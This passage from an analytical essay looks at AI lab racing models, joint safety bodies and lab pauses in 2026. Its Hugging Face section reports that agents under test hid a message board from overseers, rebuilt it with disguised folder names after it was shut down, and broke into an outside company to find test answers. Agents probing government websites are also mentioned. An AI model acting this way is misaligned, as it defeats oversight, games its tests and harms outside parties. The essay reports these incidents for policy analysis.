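Faster safety research also makes waiting more profitable. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and the threshold rises at half of racing speed. If both firms pace themselves, profits grow by 10% a year. Both do better by pacing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year, because that risk outweighs the extra growth. If safety research speeds up so that the threshold rises at 80% of racing speed, pacing brings growth of 16% a year, and a disaster risk of more than 4% a year is enough to make pacing better.

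Even so, each firm might be tempted to race while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh found that both firms race when the risk is low, while only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible in more cases and racing in fewer, but racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Labs that pool research might therefore also need a way to convince one another that they will hold back.

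It is less clear whether labs should be able to see one another's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, letting the teams learn both teams' capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. But Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models for a time can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

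Their set-up seems closer to the situation of real labs, which watch one another for years and can react, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also gives reason to worry about secrecy. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm in its model would stop if and only if its rival stopped. If the firms can't reliably see each other stop, they end up in a war of attrition.

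Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much of a safety improvement racing labs would give up. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, and each lab puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the result an illustration, not an estimate.

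He then made safety research more productive and let the labs adjust their speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old speed | Share of computing power that labs then put into capability research | Risk after labs speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | (none) |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
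| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In this illustration, labs lose roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. When safety research becomes twice as productive, they reach 95%, the most the model allows, so further improvements would reduce the risk without making them faster. But Gan holds each lab's safety spending constant. Labs might cut that spending once they had the pooled research, and would then lose more of the benefit.

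Safety research also gives labs a reason to slow down. In Gan's model, delay helps only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would just expose the world to dangerous models for longer. Pooled research is therefore more useful if the labs also slow down.

But better research does not remove the labs' main reason for racing. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's danger. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the prize for getting ahead, 0.5 from the harm the lab's speed does to others, and 0.25 from wanting its payoff sooner. Under a rule that slowed all three labs equally, nobody could get ahead, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points. They would take 69 months,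 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

A single careful lab reduces the risk much less. If one lab slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race either, according to Gan, because it provides for safety audits but lets each lab set its own speed.

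Pooling capability research might slow the labs more than pooling safety research. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing safety findings does not have this effect. Gan treats immediate publication as a benchmark because in practice labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. Labs are also unlikely to try it because they compete through their capability research.

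Gan's numbers depend on a very high starting risk of 75%. When he starts from 25%, the labs still race much faster than they would under a common rule, which would cut the risk to about 4%. But the prize explains less of the difference in speed, and the harm that each lab ignores explains more. At either starting risk, pooled research would leave most of the incentive to race in place.

### How strongly labs might respond

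Nobody has measured how much AI labs speed up when safety research improves, so the closest evidence comes from other activities. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. It also cites studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where the evidence of a large effect is especially strong. Racing drivers gain more from going slightly faster than ordinary drivers do, because it may win them the race. AI labs are probably more like the racing drivers, since there is a large prize for being ahead.

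The post also observes that measurements of safety improvements usually find some benefit. Part of the reason may be that compensation takes time. A lab that adopts a shared method makes its current models safer at once, but it needs time to train a much larger model, so any extra risk comes later. This delay also makes compensation hard to measure, because a lab that releases a riskier model two years later may have many other reasons for doing so.

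*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took part in a simplified AI race where unsafe development was faster. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their decisions.

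The participants did not run AI companies, and the experiment did not test what happens when safety takes fewer resources, so it provides little evidence about the size of risk compensation. It does support the idea that a lab's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. Shared methods that reduce the resources needed for safety might therefore matter most to a lab that has just fallen behind, provided it doesn't use the freed resources to catch up.

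## Has joint safety work changed what the labs do?

If joint safety bodies exist mainly to make the labs look responsible, we would expect them to be cheap and unable to enforce anything, companies to set them up when politicians threaten to act, and members to behave much as they would have anyway. If the bodies reduce risk, we would expect labs to test, secure or release their models differently because of them, and outsiders to be able to trace at least some of those changes to the joint work.

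Members' conduct is a better test of a joint safety body than its cost or timing. American utilities founded INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, under heavy political pressure nine months after Three Mile Island, yet it seems to have made plants safer. But better conduct isn't enough to show that a joint body worked, because a lab may also change after an accident of its own, a new law or a rival's good publicity.

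### Timing and money

| Date | Joint step | Political event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | Four labs announce the Frontier Model Forum | Seven companies had made safety commitments to the White House five days earlier |
| 25 October 2023 | The founders announce the AI Safety Fund | The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park opened a week later |
| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Forum | The AI Seoul Summit opened the next day |
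| 28 March 2025 | Members announce their information-sharing agreement | None obvious |
| 27 August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their tests of each other's models | None obvious |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms plans for a standards authority | The White House had told the labs to agree on standards, and the Hugging Face attack was two months old |

Four of the six dates fit the charge of cover, but AI policy events are now so frequent that a sceptic could find one near almost any date. The first case is also less suspicious than it looks, because the founders were partly keeping one of the commitments they had just made to the White House, which was to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. The launch would still have helped them argue that they had the problem under control.

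The charge doesn't fit the labs' two steps in 2025 well. President Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI that January, so the labs were under little federal pressure when they agreed to exchange warnings and when they tested one another's models. They may have wanted good publicity, but they had easier ways to get it than letting a competitor describe their products' faults.

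The Forum's finances fit the charge better. Its operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $52.5 billion on capital projects in 2024, or roughly $3 million every half hour. Much of Alphabet's spending went on buildings and chips unrelated to frontier models. A fairer comparison would be with members' in-house spending on safety research, but they don't publish that figure. A small budget also matters less for some kinds of joint work, since sharing a jailbreak warning costs almost nothing.

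### Whether members keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders search its models for dangerous behaviour, or had a programme for catching employees who might steal a model. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

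| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of these six, all Forum members | 74.4% |
| Average of the ten companies outside the Forum | 40.7% |

Forum membership probably explains only a little of the 34-point gap between members and the other ten companies. The Forum's entry requirements favour companies with a record of safety work. The other ten include Salesforce and Palantir, which had less reason to test for biological weapons or publish safety evaluations. The scoring is also slightly circular. One question was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers answered yes for seven companies, largely because of the Forum. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so this one could account for about a tenth of the gap.

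The researchers also found that companies that signed early scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection, a start-up that never joined and scored 36.7%. Inflection is a poor comparison, however, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after it was founded and scored lower than all its founders. This could be because membership improved companies' conduct or because the keenest companies founded the Forum.

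The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its models well but did not say so would have scored zero for security. Wang and colleagues were generous on other questions, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta, scored zero. (The results section's average of 22.9% can't be right, because 11 zeros and five scores of at most 66.7% average no more than 20.8%.) Every lab shares the problem of weight security, and the Forum had existed for 17 months by the end of 2024. Nearly two years later, Anthropic cited protecting its weights as a main reason for delaying a model.

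The study compares companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them changed. The researchers recognised this and suggested that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done differently because of it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a rough idea of change over time. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The nine companies included only four of the Forum's six members.

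| Company | Forum member | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F |

Among the Forum's members, one grade rose, one fell and two stayed the same, while three of the four non-members with an earlier grade got worse. This is mildly favourable to the Forum, but the non-members are mostly Chinese companies with different laws and customers, and letter grades from a small panel are a crude measure. The members are ahead of the non-members, but no company got more than a D+ in the index's section on existential safety, which covers preventing a catastrophe from powerful AI.

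The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened or abandoned commitments, including pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. This finding counts against the Forum more directly, because a joint body that built trust among its members should have made such pledges easier to keep.

### Safety frameworks

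The Forum is most likely to have influenced the labs' safety frameworks, but the order of events suggests the influence was modest. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Forum published its analysis of what frameworks have in common later in 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft released theirs in February 2025, so they could have drawn on the Forum's work. But at the Seoul summit they had promised governments to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris that month. That promise explains why they wrote frameworks at all, and they could have copied much of the content from their rivals.

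The Forum may still have helped with details, such as the similar wording of the members' biological thresholds, but the frameworks are not strict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave its highest score, 34%, to Anthropic. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and do not make clear who could order a pause. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry's standards can slip without any company breaking its own rules, as with a moving baseline.

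Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that after the change, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a rival. By then Anthropic had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum for more than two and a half years. If the Forum had given it confidence that other labs would also pause, it would have had less reason to make its own caution depend on them.

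### The attack on Hugging Face

A joint warning system should be most useful for events like the July 2026 attack. Two OpenAI researchers described the attack at the Black Hat security conference, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*.

1. In May, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model by giving agents almost impossible tasks. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software repository.
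2. Agents working on separate tests began to exchange discoveries and divide up the work. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for about two months.
3. On 4 July, OpenAI found the message board after the agents' activity caused an internal outage. It shut the board down, fixed the flaw and thought it had solved the problem.
4. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board by disguising messages as the names of new folders. They then looked for answers to their tests outside OpenAI's network and broke into Hugging Face.
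5. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own models to it publicly on 21 July.

By this account, no joint body detected anything. An outage alerted OpenAI to the first message board, and Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the attack. OpenAI knew 12 days before Hugging Face's announcement that its agents had been communicating secretly. It could have warned other members through the Forum, which might have led them to check their own systems. Whether it did is unknown. The Forum's warnings are confidential, so the lack of a public warning isn't evidence either way.

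IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. Outsiders chosen by one lab therefore carried out the public investigation. Its lessons reached at least one competitor through ordinary publication, without a consortium. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to METR's report when describing the attack and urged every frontier company to act as though its own agents had been responsible.

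Other members had similar accidents. Eastland reported in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that breaches at Anthropic and Meta had added to calls in Washington and Silicon Valley for more thorough safety reviews. Either no useful warning circulated among members in time or it did not help, though some of these breaches may have happened before anyone knew enough to warn the others. The clearest connection between the attack and joint safety work is that the attack made SAFA more urgent.

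### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training several times during the year.

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably cost the company a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- In August, OpenAI described a two-week training pause and new security controls after the Hugging Face attack, as Kahn (2026) noted in a Fortune newsletter.
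- In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

The companies seem to have taken each of these steps alone. OpenAI's pauses mostly followed its own accidents and tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". He said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic gave something up to make this change, but nobody has traced the change to a joint body.

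The pauses also contradict the most pessimistic version of the race argument, that no lab will slow down unless its rivals agree to. Amodei attributes them to what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it the same day. Competition for staff and reputation can evidently spread a safety practice faster than a working group can.

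thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that it is a good bargain. Anthropic can best pull other companies towards its safety practices if it is ahead, so it has to help push the race for capabilities forward. If even its best practices are far from adequate, as he believes, it may do more harm by speeding up the race than good by setting an example. He also points out that the method would work from second place.

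### How much did Anthropic give up?

Along with the November delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

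Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But shortly before the essay, METR, which Anthropic had let review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even a year with a complete six-week stop would bring nearly 1.8 times the progress of the year before. Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training for one model, which set it back relative to its rivals but still left it progressing much faster than it had been.

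Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a sceptical software developer, objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also released new versions of its products in September and November. Its share prospectus disclosed on 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to investors. The developer trusts securities law more than the company's promises, and concedes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also came a month before Anthropic's essay, which makes it less likely that the company invented the delay for the essay.

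### The labs' calls for legislation

On the day of Amodei's essay, several leaders of competing labs asked for limits on AI. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times as *'Beyond our control'*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable a superintelligent system becomes relative to people. According to an Axios article republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no way forward without regulation.

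Amodei gave the most detail. He proposed that Congress:

1. require companies to assess the risks of a model, including before they train it or use it internally;
2. have government agencies or licensed organisations test and audit models, with the power to block dangerous ones;
3. place outside evaluators inside the companies;
4. make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor;
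5. let regulators block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Lab employees had made a similar appeal in a July statement signed by more than 1,200 people, including senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). These companies are four of the Forum's six members, yet their employees turned to the US government.

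Supporters of the cover theory can read this as an admission. Companies that had run a joint safety body for more than three years were telling the public that voluntary work could not control the race. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios observed, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Asking for regulation commits a company to little while nobody is about to pass any. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" because of the burden on small developers. The Business Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI backed three bills to tighten controls on chip exports. Those bills would mostly burden Nvidia and Chinese companies, so the labs' support is weak evidence that they would accept limits on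 themselves.

But these labs were not using joint bodies to argue that law is unnecessary. In a June essay, Amodei noted that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thought the evidence from these disclosures could help legislators design stricter rules later.

### Did joint bodies prepare the ground for law?

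One reply to the critics is that legislators build on voluntary work. Safety frameworks are the best example. A few labs wrote them voluntarily, governments then persuaded more companies to do so, and California's law now requires large developers to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice also asks for frameworks. The Forum's technical reports may have made these rules easier to write by describing what a framework normally contains.

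The reply is right about voluntary practice but gives the joint bodies too much credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks when the Forum analysed them. Three of Amodei's five principles (the evaluators inside companies, the waiting period and the wider power to slow development) draw more on banking supervision and Anthropic's own experiments than on the Forum. The other two are closer to the Forum's work, namely its guidance on risk thresholds and the tests that the AI Safety Fund paid for.

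The Forum's May 2026 brief on incident reporting may prove to be another contribution. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. There is no evidence that Trahan used the brief, and the Hugging Face attack gave her an obvious reason to act without it.

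It is even harder to tell whether joint bodies delayed legislation. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI between the Forum's launch and December 2026, as one would expect if the Forum had reassured legislators. But the president opposed restrictions and the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected to a federal regulator, so Congress might not have passed one anyway.

The labs' sincerity will be easier to judge in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues report that voters cared a lot about AI. A lab takes a bigger risk by supporting a bill that is likely to pass than by writing an essay, especially if the bill would delay its own next model. Labs will also face pressure for stricter measures than they want. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts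 and Lawmakers Warn*, safety experts thought Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. If the labs cite SAFA or the Forum as a reason to weaken the bills, the charge that their joint safety work is a cover will become much stronger.

### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the evidence that could distinguish the two accounts is private. A lab that changed its safeguards after a Forum warning would have little reason to say so, because that would mean admitting a weakness and might expose the member that found it. The same goes for a lab that quietly dropped a feature after a rival tested it. The lack of public examples is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that joint work has changed nothing, though the labs have been willing to publicise their unilateral pauses.

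Labs also know things about their own models that the Forum and the public don't. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of the report. If these employees are right, a joint body that sees only released models misses the models that matter most.

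Evaluators inside the labs, with the same access as employees, could fill some of these gaps. They could check when Anthropic had planned to begin training, or whether a competitor's warning led OpenAI to change a safeguard. Their findings would be most useful if they worked under the same rules at every lab, because the public would otherwise have to compare companies using whatever each had agreed to show.
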